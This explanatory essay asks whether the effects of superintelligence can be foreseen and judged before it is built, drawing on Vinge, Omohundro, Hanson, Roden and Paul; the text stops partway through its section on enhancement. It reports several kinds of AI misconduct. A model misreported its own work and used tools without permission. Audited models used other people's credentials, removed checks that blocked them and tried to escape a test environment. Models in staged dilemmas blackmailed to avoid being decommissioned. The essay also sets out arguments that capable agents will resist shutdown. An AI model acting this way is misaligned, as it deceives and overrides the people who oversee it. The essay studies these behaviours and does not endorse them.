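# Can the consequences of superintelligence be assessed before it is built, and how should post-human outcomes be judged?

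## What is being decided, and what would an advance assessment need?

Superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every field of thought. No company has announced one, but several are working towards it, and people inside and outside those companies disagree about whether anyone should build it, and when. An advance assessment judges, before superintelligence exists, whether building it is better than delaying it or never building it. This is hard partly because the consequences may resemble nothing on record, and may include beings so unlike us that we cannot readily tell whether their lives are good.

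### The basic terms

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) gives a fairly standard picture of superintelligence, in which cheap machines could replace almost all human labour, including scientific research, and economic growth becomes much faster, plausibly by several orders of magnitude. The paper assumes this scenario and does not try to prove that it will happen. The American government has adopted a broader use of the term. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026). For now the new term covers the same systems as the old one, including quite ordinary ones.

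In an intelligence explosion, early superintelligent systems design better ones, which design better ones still, and each round may take less time than the one before. Bostrom and colleagues trace the idea to a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. AI companies now call the loop recursive self-improvement. An intelligence explosion matters for an advance assessment because it could leave very little time between a system that people can still test and correct and one they cannot.

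An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its makers or humanity intend it to pursue. GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of this, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, cancelled its release in September 2026. According to the Wall Street Journal account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model did not always tell users the truth about what it had and had not done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools even where that might be unsafe. These defects are serious in a product, and they could be impossible to correct in a system more capable than the people supervising it.

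An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of the value the future could have had. Competition between countries could lead to the second kind. Bostrom and colleagues worry that a country that protects artificial minds from mistreatment may lose business to one that does not, until the protections wear away everywhere. If artificial minds can suffer, if they come to outnumber humans, and if nobody can ever reverse the arrangement, that future would be an existential catastrophe even though many humans survive.

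A post-human outcome is a future in which the beings that shape events are no longer humans as we know them. There are three main kinds:

- **Machines in charge.** AI systems run the economy, the laboratories and the governments, and send self-replicating spacecraft to settle other star systems. Humans may live comfortably, or badly, or not at all, but they no longer steer.
- **Uploaded minds.** Engineers scan a person's brain and run it as software. Such a person could keep periodic backup copies, so that a fatal accident would cost only the memories since the last copy.
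- **Heavily altered people.** Parents or states redesign human biology until the results think and live very differently from us. A small step in this direction is already on the table: the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have suggested creating a team of genetically engineered "supergeniuses" to help the world through the arrival of superintelligence.

A post-human outcome is not necessarily an existential catastrophe. It would be one if a misaligned machine killed everyone and took over. If a population freely chose to upload itself and flourished, perhaps nothing important would be lost, though some people would say that nearly everything would be. Much of the dispute over superintelligence is about which post-human outcomes count as existential catastrophes.

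### How near developers say they are

Developers' forecasts leave little time for making such a judgement. In February 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away (Hindustan Times, *Couple of years away from superintelligence*). By autumn OpenAI had announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company also says that it does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of its rival Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been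 advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The strongest systems are not public. In November the news site Axios, drawing on more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees at both companies question whether these models are safe to release, and that some want training to stop while others think the problem can be fixed (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*). Axios also reported that an Anthropic mathematician had used one such model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers. A researcher quoted in the same report expects that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully" (Tom's Hardware, *Frontier AI employees alarmed*). Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe,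 and that it may hold back releases even at a cost. OpenAI states in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has already paused some internal training and held models back to meet its safety standards. AI companies have commercial reasons to describe their products as powerful, so their forecasts deserve some discount, but their decisions to delay those products are harder to dismiss as advertising because delays cost them money.

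### Build soon, build later, never build

Building soon means going ahead about as fast as the technology allows. Bostrom comes closest to defending this. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares the years of life people stand to gain with the risk that everyone dies, and concludes that people now alive can expect longer lives if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. But he often favours a brief pause between reaching the capability and fully deploying it.

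Building later means delaying on purpose and using the extra time. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers spend the time on alignment. On this argument, a delay is useful only to the extent that people can learn during it. Amodei sees little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause, because the models of that time were too weak to show the faults that researchers needed to study. Today's models show many of those faults.

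"Later" can mean delays of very different lengths. Amodei's legislative proposals include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successor. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban by treaty with no end date, though Bostrom reads them as favouring superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay. Anyone who compares "now" with "later" therefore has to state how long the delay would be and what would happen during it.

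One option is never to build superintelligence. US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

These options simplify the real situation. Bostrom expects that superintelligence might arrive through many small advances and deployments rather than on a single day, and he uses one launch date only because it makes the structure of the choice easier to see. The risk attached to each option is not fixed either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei objects to the picture of AI as a roll of cosmic dice, arguing that the odds depend on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their systems. Each option therefore needs to specify who builds superintelligence and under what rules, as well as when.

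It also matters who is choosing. No single company can bring about "never", because others can carry on if it stops. Amodei emphasizes this point and calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Amodei leads a company whose business depends on continued development, and supporters of a ban can answer that feasibility depends partly on what companies and governments are willing to agree to. His commercial interest doesn't change the fact that one developer can't achieve "never" alone, but the world as a whole may still have good reason to prefer it.

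### Why "never" is also a risky path

Bostrom argues that never building superintelligence also carries risks, so people are choosing between "different risky trajectories". About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. Humanity also faces some continuing risk of existential catastrophe from sources other than AI, and Bostrom expects that risk to grow as other powerful technologies appear. Critics have compared developing superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. A patient who refuses surgery still has the disease, and although they will probably survive any one day, the small daily risks add up.

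The argument shows that "never" has drawbacks, but not how large they are. The daily deaths count against "never" only to the extent that superintelligence would prevent them, which is itself a forecast about an untried technology, and ordinary medicine will prevent some of them anyway. These deaths, however terrible, also don't threaten the survival of humanity, which has always lived with them. Risks such as an engineered pandemic do threaten it, and superintelligence could increase or reduce those risks. An aligned system might help to counter new bioweapons and avoid wars, but Bostrom and colleagues warn that superintelligence might also lead to the discovery of a "doomsday device" that is cheap and easy to build. The world is therefore dangerous without superintelligence, but we can't conclude from that whether building it would make the world safer.

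### The parts of an assessment

Any serious comparison of the three options needs five things:

- a list of **options**, specific enough to tell apart: who builds, when, and under what safeguards;
- the **possible outcomes** of each option, from extinction to flourishing, post-human outcomes included;
- a **probability** for each outcome, or at least some idea of which outcomes are more likely;
- a **value** for each outcome, so that one can call it better or worse than another, and by roughly how much;
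- a **rule for choosing** that turns all this into a decision.

The best-known rule is to pick the option with the highest expected value. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A bet that pays £100 if a fair coin lands heads, and nothing if it lands tails, has an expected value of £50.

The arithmetic is easy, but the answer depends heavily on whose good goes into it. On the person-affecting view, an outcome is good or bad according to how it affects people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On the impersonal view, the good or bad in the lives of all possible future beings counts, including those who exist only if we choose one way. The two can disagree completely about the same facts. Suppose that people now alive have 40 more years each on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give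 them 1,000. Building it soon carries a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone. Building it a century from now, when everyone now alive has died, carries a 5 per cent risk. Success at either date leads to 10 trillion future lives, and failure to none. With these invented figures:

- Person-affecting view: building soon gives 0.80 × 1,000 = 800 expected years per living person, and building later gives 40.
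- Impersonal view: building soon gives 0.80 × 10 trillion = 8 trillion expected future lives, and building later gives 0.95 × 10 trillion = 9.5 trillion.

So the person-affecting view favours building soon, by a wide margin, and the impersonal view favours waiting. The impersonal view also counts the extra years of people now alive, but there are too few such people to change its ranking. The choice also depends on the decision rule. Someone who ranks options by their worst possible result would wait even on the person-affecting view, because 40 more years of life are better than immediate death.

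Bostrom and colleagues find the same division in what people want from the technology. One aim is that life originating on Earth should *eventually* reach its full potential. Another is that progress should come *soon enough* for people now alive to enjoy it. They do not say how to weigh these aims, since the weights depend on a person's values. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only the person-affecting side. He explains in a preface to the online posting that an impersonal analysis would have made the text too long, and that deciding which timeline is best all things considered would mean including other important factors.

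### Foreseeing and valuing

Assessing superintelligence in advance requires predicting the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and judging how good each outcome would be. Writers on superintelligence often treat these as a single problem of uncertainty, but a person could solve either one without solving the other.

AI companies already face the problem of foresight on a small scale. OpenAI can measure its models' progress without knowing what abilities that progress will bring. It uses a measure called perplexity, which records how well a model predicts the next piece of a text; lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, lists what models could do as the logarithm of this figure fell. At about 0.99 they could hold a fluent conversation, at about 0.91 they could make good use of step-by-step reasoning, and below 0.8 they gained transformative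 abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki stresses that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. More should appear between 0.68 and 0.7, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

Even with a perfect forecast, we would still have to judge whether the outcome is good. Suppose we knew for certain that in 2200 the world will hold ten billion uploaded minds and no biological humans, that every upload chose to be uploaded, and that they all describe themselves as happy. Whether that future is good depends on whether software can feel anything, whether an uploaded copy is the same person as the original, and whether the end of human bodies and births is a loss in itself. Predicting the uploads' behavior in more detail would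 not settle any of these questions. By contrast, almost everyone agrees that human extinction in a war against machines would be terrible, and the argument is over how likely it is.

One approach is to limit what the assessment has to value. Bostrom's timing paper counts years of human life, adjusted for quality, and deliberately leaves aside what it calls "arcane" considerations, including digital minds with moral status. This is a reasonable way to make a first calculation possible, but it removes most post-human outcomes from the comparison. The philosopher David Roden holds that these outcomes cannot simply be left out. We are obliged to evaluate the post-humans we may create but may be unable to, a problem he calls the posthuman impasse.

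## Can anyone predict what a mind cleverer than ours would do?

The best-known argument that nobody can predict what a cleverer mind would do comes from Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his recollection of first meeting the problem as a young author. He had tried to write something close to a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected it, writing "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

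### Vinge's horizon

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, made this difficulty into an argument about the future of the world. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People will create minds more intelligent than any human, whether by building computers, linking people to machines or improving the brain. Competition is so strong that a law against it would only ensure that someone else got there first. Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.
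2. Those minds will speed up progress and set off an intelligence explosion. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works. Humans can try things out in their heads, thousands of times faster, and machines could run such trials faster again.
3. The new minds will differ from us as much as we differ from animals, so our models of how the world works will no longer apply.
4. There is therefore a horizon, the "Singularity", beyond which we cannot predict.

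The argument depends mainly on the claim that our models will no longer apply. Machines could improve machines very quickly and still do predictable things, just as physicists can calculate the course of a very fast nuclear chain reaction. Vinge distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a humanlike mind running at high speed, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different kind. A community of human minds running a million times faster than ours would get through a thousand years of thought in about nine hours. We could not keep up with them, but we would know a good deal about what they wanted.

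Vinge illustrates strong superhumanity by imagining a dog's mind run at enormous speed. Even a thousand years of dog life may not add up to a single human insight. This is a good reason to think that we could not have a superintelligence's thoughts, but a weaker reason to think that we could predict nothing about its behaviour. A dog that will never understand its owner's job can still learn when the owner comes home. Vinge himself predicts that a superhuman mind would talk its way out of confinement, that competition would favour machines with fewer safety rules, and that strongly superhuman minds would copy and merge parts of themselves.

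### Predicting the winner without the moves

The main reply to Vinge comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term "Vingean uncertainty" for our state of knowledge when we face a more intelligent agent. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment to which Yudkowsky was the main contributor, explains it with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. A weaker player therefore cannot predict them, but can predict that Deep Blue will win, and can be more confident of this the stronger the program is.

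Arbital makes the point more exact with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you, knowing no better, give each a probability of 5 per cent. RandomBlue picks its move at random using your probabilities. You then have the same expectations for both programs' moves on any single turn, but you expect to lose the game to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. You therefore know something about how the game will end that your guesses about the next move don't include.

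If Deep Blue plays a move that looks strange to you, you should expect to lose sooner. It plays a move only if it estimates that the move gives it a better chance of winning than any other, so you have probably missed something. A strange move from RandomBlue is probably a bad one, and should raise your estimate of your own chances.

Yudkowsky's reply lets us predict results if we know the goal. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written it. If Deep Blue had been just as likely to be trying to lose, we could not have used its skill to predict the winner. Even when we know the goal, we can't predict everything about the result. We can expect Deep Blue to win without knowing whether its queen will survive. Similarly, a superintelligence whose goal was to cure cancer would probably cure it, but we would not know what would happen to everything the goal leaves out, which is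 most of what people care about. And if two superintelligences had opposing goals, we could not predict which would succeed, just as we could not predict which of two copies of Deep Blue would win a match.

Using AI to supervise AI doesn't remove the difficulty. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* extends the argument to agents that build their own successors. A machine that designs a cleverer machine cannot predict its successor's exact actions, and it too must rely on knowing what the successor is trying to achieve.

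### Means that suit almost any goal

We can infer some things about an agent even if we don't know its goal. In an example from Arbital, people find a giant alien machine. They could work out from its superconducting cables that its builders wanted to move electricity efficiently, even if they never learned what the electricity was for.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, keep their goals from being changed, avoid damage and acquire resources. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) combined this claim with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If both are right,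 we could predict many of a highly intelligent system's intermediate goals, even though we could infer little about its final goal from its intelligence.

The core of the argument fits in one line of mathematics. Let *A* be the set of outcomes that an agent can bring about now, and *B* the larger set that it could bring about with more money, energy or computers. *B* contains everything in *A*, so for any way *u* of scoring outcomes,

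max of *u* over *B* ≥ max of *u* over *A*.

More resources therefore never make the best available outcome worse, whatever the agent wants. Being switched off usually shrinks the set, so most goals give an agent some reason to avoid it. But the inequality leaves out what the agent must give up to get the resources, and it matters little to an agent with a small task that it can already finish. It also doesn't apply to an agent that follows rules without ranking outcomes.

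Omohundro's favourite example is a robot that wants only to play good chess. In the version given in Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), someone tries to change the robot's goals so that it also plays checkers. The robot's present goals give it a reason to resist, because playing checkers would leave less time for chess. It also has reasons to store copies of its data in different places and to learn to detect deception. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, found such arguments compelling but mainly philosophical, and set out to model them mathematically.

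The sharpest objection is that all this misunderstands what a program's goal is. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that a chess program searches only the space of moves its designers defined, and that its goal has no meaning outside that space. More computing power would make it better at chess but would never lead it to steal a computer. This is correct about Deep Blue, but the AI agents of 2026 can take almost any action a person can take at a keyboard. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that the company's audits have caught models using other people's credentials to complete tasks, removing checks that blocked their progress, and trying to break out of a sealed-off test environment to recover lost data. In these cases, getting access was useful for the tasks the models already had.

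Omohundro says these tendencies will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so we can use instrumental convergence to predict only what a superintelligence would do by default. To predict what a particular superintelligence would do, we also need to know how well its developers counteracted these tendencies.

### What physics rules out

Even a superintelligence cannot break the laws of physics. A spacecraft that leaves in 2100 cannot reach a star 1,000 light years away before 3100. A civilization that runs on sunlight can use at most about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, the Sun's total output. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which limits how much ordinary computing anyone can do with a given supply of energy.

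There are also limits to what any mind can predict. The research group AI Impacts calculated them for a game of pinball, in which uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After twelve bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, so an error the size of an atom has become a couple of centimetres, about the size of a disk. Nobody can measure the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom, so even a superintelligence could not predict the thirteenth bounce. It might still be excellent at pinball, because a player with flippers can correct the ball's path during the game. Limits on prediction therefore don't restrict control to the same degree.

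These ceilings are reliable unless present physics is badly wrong, but they are very high. They rule out settling the galaxy within a century, but they allow both human extinction and a world without disease, so physics alone does little to help us decide whether to build superintelligence.

### *The Age of Em*

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, attempts a much more detailed analysis in *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumes one new technology, the uploading of human minds as emulations, or "ems", and uses ordinary economics and other social science to work out what would follow.

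Hanson's central argument is that competition pushes wages down to about the cost of running an em, which is mostly hardware, energy and cooling. A firm can copy a trained em very cheaply, so it keeps adding copies as long as each earns more than it costs to run. Biological humans can't live on such wages, and those who do well live on their investments. Since factories can make workers as fast as they make computers, the economy might double every month or so. Hanson also describes em cities, law and mating.

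Critics can object that Hanson assumes ems will come before other machines as capable as people, whereas developers have built today's strongest AI without scanning anyone's brain. Ems might also not stay human for long. If their owners could edit them, competition would reward edits that made them more productive, and a social science based on humans would apply less and less. Hanson therefore assumes that ems are hard to modify and considers only an era that might last just a year or two of calendar time. Each added detail also makes a forecast less likely to be entirely right, and ten independent claims that are each 80 per cent likely have only an 11 per cent chance of all being true. Hanson allows for this uncertainty, and expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30 per cent of the futures in which his main assumptions hold and in at least 10 per cent of futures overall.

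The wage argument holds up against these objections better than the rest of the book. It assumes only that workers are cheap to copy and that firms compete, and an AI system with no human ancestry could be such a worker. Hanson's account of mating also depends on human psychology, and his picture of comfortable human investors depends on a legal system that keeps protecting their property after they are no longer useful.

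### Does training fix a model's goals?

Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goals into it, whereas developers train a language model on text and examples, then test whether it behaves as they hoped. Optimists think this works better than anyone could reasonably have expected. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* sets out their argument that models absorb human values from the human writing used to train them, and that developers can correct mistakes from one version to the next. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models were pretty well aligned, but he was still very worried about future ones.

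The most detailed evidence comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. They placed Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas where a model could pursue its goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. Then they tried different kinds of extra training on one model, Claude Sonnet 4, and measured how often it still misbehaved. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

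| Extra training | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of refusing in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also reason about ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

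Training on advice gave the most encouraging result. The model's behaviour on the test improved even though the training was quite different, with the user facing the dilemma and the model only discussing it. Training on dilemmas like those in the test was less reassuring, because it reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues say they lack systematic evidence on how their methods work in more capable models.

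Their experiments also bear on instrumental convergence. One model reasoned that being decommissioned would end its ability to serve its assigned goal, so it should use an engineer's affair as leverage, which is very close to Omohundro's argument. But Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in fiction do. Misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If the behaviour comes from models' own reasoning that survival is useful, it should become more common as they become more intelligent, whereas if they are imitating science fiction, training on better stories may fix it. When the researchers trained a model on documents about good conduct and stories of admirable AIs, its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

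Other work suggests that developers cannot infer a model's goals from its final training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models could still end up with different values. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, is more pessimistic than Kutasov and colleagues. He reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading what they do write.

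Testing can make up for only part of this. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot put a model in every possible situation, that models may recognize a test, and that evidence that justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next. Still, in one study, models that scored better on its tests also tended to behave better in real use.

A superintelligence would face situations further from its training than any that researchers have yet tested. The evidence shows that nobody could now state its goals as confidently as Deep Blue's programmers could state Deep Blue's, though it doesn't show that those goals would be bad. The evidence also casts some doubt on instrumental convergence, since a system whose character changes from one context to another may have no stable goal to protect. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), Omohundro argues that self-improvement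 would make systems behave increasingly like the consistent agents of economic theory. His argument is theoretical, but if it is right, the doubt would shrink as systems rewrote themselves.

### What is predictable in principle

We can predict some things about a future with superintelligence without knowing anyone's goals. Humans would lose almost any contest of skill with a superintelligence, and no machine would travel faster than light. Other predictions hold only under certain conditions. A system with lasting, ambitious goals will seek resources and resist being switched off, unless someone has counteracted these tendencies. If markets and property survive, cheap copies of the system will drive down the price of labour.

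We can't list a superintelligence's inventions or strategies in advance, because we would have to invent them ourselves. Nor can we predict whatever depends on those inventions, which probably includes much of how post-humans would live. Roden goes further and holds that we cannot infer post-humans' traits beforehand at all.

Vinge's argument does not imply that we will always be ignorant of a superintelligence's goals. Researchers may learn to instil goals reliably, or to read them from a model's internal workings, and they could do this work on systems weaker than superintelligence. This would give a delay a specific purpose. If the research succeeded, people could predict far more about the results of building superintelligence, even though its moves would remain as hard to predict as Deep Blue's.

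## If we could foresee a post-human life, could we judge it?

Even with a perfect forecast of post-human life, we would not know whether that life was worth bringing about. Roden (2013) argues in *The Disconnection Thesis* that nobody can judge this beforehand, and concludes that we have an interest in making post-humans or becoming them.

### The impasse

Roden begins by arguing that if our technology produces post-humans, our actions will have led to whatever follows, and the stakes for us will be very high. We therefore have a duty to evaluate the possible results, so that we can make good ones more likely and bad ones less likely. Roden calls this *accounting* for post-humans. The alternative is to *discount* them by judging a technology only by its effects on humans and modestly enhanced humans. Roden thinks that would be irresponsible, since it could leave out the largest effects of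 what we do.

Even if we could foresee a post-human life, we might be unable to judge it. Vinge emphasized how much cleverer than us post-humans might be. Roden adds that their experience might be so different from ours that we could not tell whether it was worth having. Human experience belongs to a self with one body, and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has argued that its structure depends on that single body. A swarm intelligence made of many moving units might have experiences but no self. Our moral theories would then be hard to apply. Liberals, for instance, value a person's ability to form and revise a plan of life, but a being without a self might not experience its life as something that could go well or badly.

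Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* describes an economy of software agents that trade too fast for conscious beings to keep up, and that pulverize inhabited planets for materials. Readers know that this future is dreadful because Stross decided what it contains, but people who met real post-humans would have no author to tell them what those post-humans were like.

Roden's posthuman impasse is that we must account for post-humans, may be unable to, and must not discount them. It requires only that descendants of present humans could stop being human through technical change. The route and speed of that change don't matter, so the impasse doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion.

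Roden doesn't judge post-human lives by appeal to a human essence, a property that nothing human can lack, because essences seem to play no part in our best scientific explanations of how living things and societies arose. If humans had an essence and it were the capacity for moral reasoning, we could judge each route to post-humanity simply by whether it destroyed that capacity. Because Roden rejects this approach, he needs another way to say what makes a being post-human.

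### What disconnection means

Roden's definition has four parts:

- The *Wide Human* is the planet-wide system made up of biological humans and the languages, institutions, animals and machines that they depend on and that depend on them.
- An entity is *a wide human* just so long as it depends on this system to keep functioning and contributes to it in some degree. You are one, and so is your toothbrush.
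- A *wide human descendant* is anything that results from a technically mediated process caused by a part of the Wide Human, or by an earlier wide human descendant.
- A wide human descendant is *post-human* if and only if it has ceased to belong to the Wide Human as a result of technical alteration, or is a wide descendant of such a being.

Leaving the system in this way is called *disconnection*. *Disconnection at the Limit* (Roden, 2018) restricts the term to agents, because otherwise a discarded mobile phone would count as post-human. Today's AI systems don't qualify, since people still build, power and maintain them. A superintelligence that ruled the world from data centres staffed by human technicians might not qualify either, even though humans would no longer shape events. The definition concerns independence, and Roden deliberately leaves open what post-humans would think or feel.

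### Why Roden says that judgement must wait

A trait is *diachronically emergent* if it results from a process that takes time and nobody can infer it from the state in which the process began. People can find out about it only by letting the process run. Roden argues that the morally important traits of post-humans are like this:

1. Many unrelated technologies might lead to a disconnection, and knowing that one of them did so would tell us nothing about what the resulting beings were like.
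2. The only sure proof that a technology is feasible is a working prototype.
3. Once a prototype exists, a disconnection may already be beginning.
4. So nobody can predict the morally important traits of post-humans before a disconnection happens.

After one disconnection, observers could predict others of the same type. Roden concludes that our interest in accounting for post-humans gives us an interest in creating the conditions that would let us do so. His earlier outline of the argument, *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, recommends becoming post-human over merely watching, because those who change may be able to shape what post-human life is like.

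The fourth step doesn't follow from the first three. They show that we don't know which technology will work, but we might still be able to predict what a given technology would produce. Nobody has uploaded a mind, but a faithful copy of a person would at first think much as that person did. Emergence is also a matter of degree. OpenAI couldn't predict which abilities its models would gain as they improved, but it could predict that they would keep improving. We may be able to predict fairly well what the first post-humans will be like, but nothing about their remote descendants.

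There is also a gap between Roden's definition, which is about independence, and his worry, which is about strange experience. A being could have either without the other. For example, a swarm mind with no self might run entirely on electricity that humans supply. People could then study the kind of experience that troubles Roden without any disconnection.

### A verdict after the fact

Roden's duty to evaluate is meant to help people steer towards good outcomes, and judging an irreversible act afterwards can't do that. Suppose that creating some kind of post-human is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100, and that not creating them is worth 0. People who could learn the answer first would go ahead only in the good case, and could expect 0.5 × 100 = 50. People who learn it only after acting can expect 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 0, the same as if they had never learned it. If they could run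 a trial and undo a bad result, losing 10 in the process, they could expect 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45. In this example, learning the answer after acting is worth nearly as much as learning it first, but only if people can turn back.

A verdict reached after post-humans exist might still guide later choices, such as whether other humans should follow the first to become post-human. But disconnected beings can function and reproduce without us, so we might be unable to act on a bad verdict.

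Small trials look like a better way to learn. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested approaching life-changing decisions through reversible steps, such as living together before marrying, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*. Roden's theory allows for such steps, because he expects that disconnection may be gradual and that some beings might think in both human and post-human ways and so interpret for the rest. For example, a volunteer could try a removable brain implant and describe its effects, or researchers could run one unusual mind on an isolated computer.

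Such trials have limits, because taking out the implant might not restore the volunteer's earlier values, and switching off a mind might kill someone. A small change may also reveal little about a large one. And a long series of acceptable steps can lead people to an outcome they would have refused if offered it all at once. The encyclopedia gives the example of love, in which decades together transform people even though no single coffee or dinner does. Ullmann-Margalit used the term "drifting" for entering a new life through inertia. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) extends her ideas to groups and argues that AI systems can make a path look chosen when people have merely gone along with it.

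Roden also considers an objection from the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on people whose activity might do widespread harm. If nobody can show beforehand that a disconnection will go well, perhaps nobody should cause one. Roden answers that the strictest version of the principle is self-defeating, because it forbids every act with uncertain long-term effects, including giving up a technology. A reasonable version requires some evidence of danger before restricting anything, and if post-human traits are emergent, that evidence will not exist until a disconnection is close. Nobody in the nineteenth century could have predicted the effects of computer programming from the formal logic of Boole and Frege. Roden concludes that moderate precaution is compatible with trying to create post-humans.

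This refutes the strict version, but caution still makes sense. If the warning signs appear only near the threshold, it is sensible to approach slowly and keep the ability to stop. As the reviewer of Roden's book *Posthuman Life* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out, we might not notice that we are crossing a bridge until we have crossed it. Some warnings have come early, though. OpenAI's audits caught models trying to break out of a test environment while the models still depended on humans for everything. Roden also says in an earlier outline that precaution makes sense only when we know the worst case. But in his 2013 paper, he says that some disconnections could lead to rapid human extinction. People can take precautions against that without knowing whether something worse is possible.

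### Paul's vampire

Anyone who follows Roden's advice and becomes post-human to judge post-human life may no longer judge by the same values. The philosopher L. A. Paul has studied this problem in individual lives. In *Becoming a Vampire* (2014), she imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire, by a painless bite. All your friends have done it. They drink the blood of cows and chickens, and they say their lives have a meaning they never had before. When you ask for details, they reply that you have to be a vampire to know what it's like.

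To choose by expected value, you must first put a value on each possible outcome. Paul argues that you can't do that when deciding whether to become a vampire. People normally value a future by imagining themselves in it, and no human can imagine being a vampire. Praise from friends who have already become vampires is suspect too, since they now have vampires' preferences.

An experience is transformative in Paul's sense if it teaches you something you could not have learned without it and also changes what you care about. Tasting durian, a pungent fruit, for the first time teaches you something but does not change what you care about. Becoming a vampire would do both, and according to Paul, having a first child does too.

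Even if we had good evidence about the result, part of the difficulty would remain. In a talk for the website Edge, Paul imagines someone who loves life without children but who, according to all the research, would be much happier as a parent. To maximize happiness, this person must let a future self with different values replace the present one. It is unclear why the present self should agree to that, or why its refusal should be decisive. Similarly, people who had uploaded themselves might all say they had chosen well, but their judgment would partly reflect values that uploading had given them.

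### Is it rational to choose enhancement?

Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non‑)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, apply Paul's argument to people who might alter their own minds:

1. A choice is rational only if the person choosing considers enough substantial information.
2. Nobody can get enough information about a transformative experience before choosing to have it.
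3. Some human enhancements are transformative experiences, or lead to them.
4. So it is sometimes impossible in principle to choose rationally to enhance oneself.

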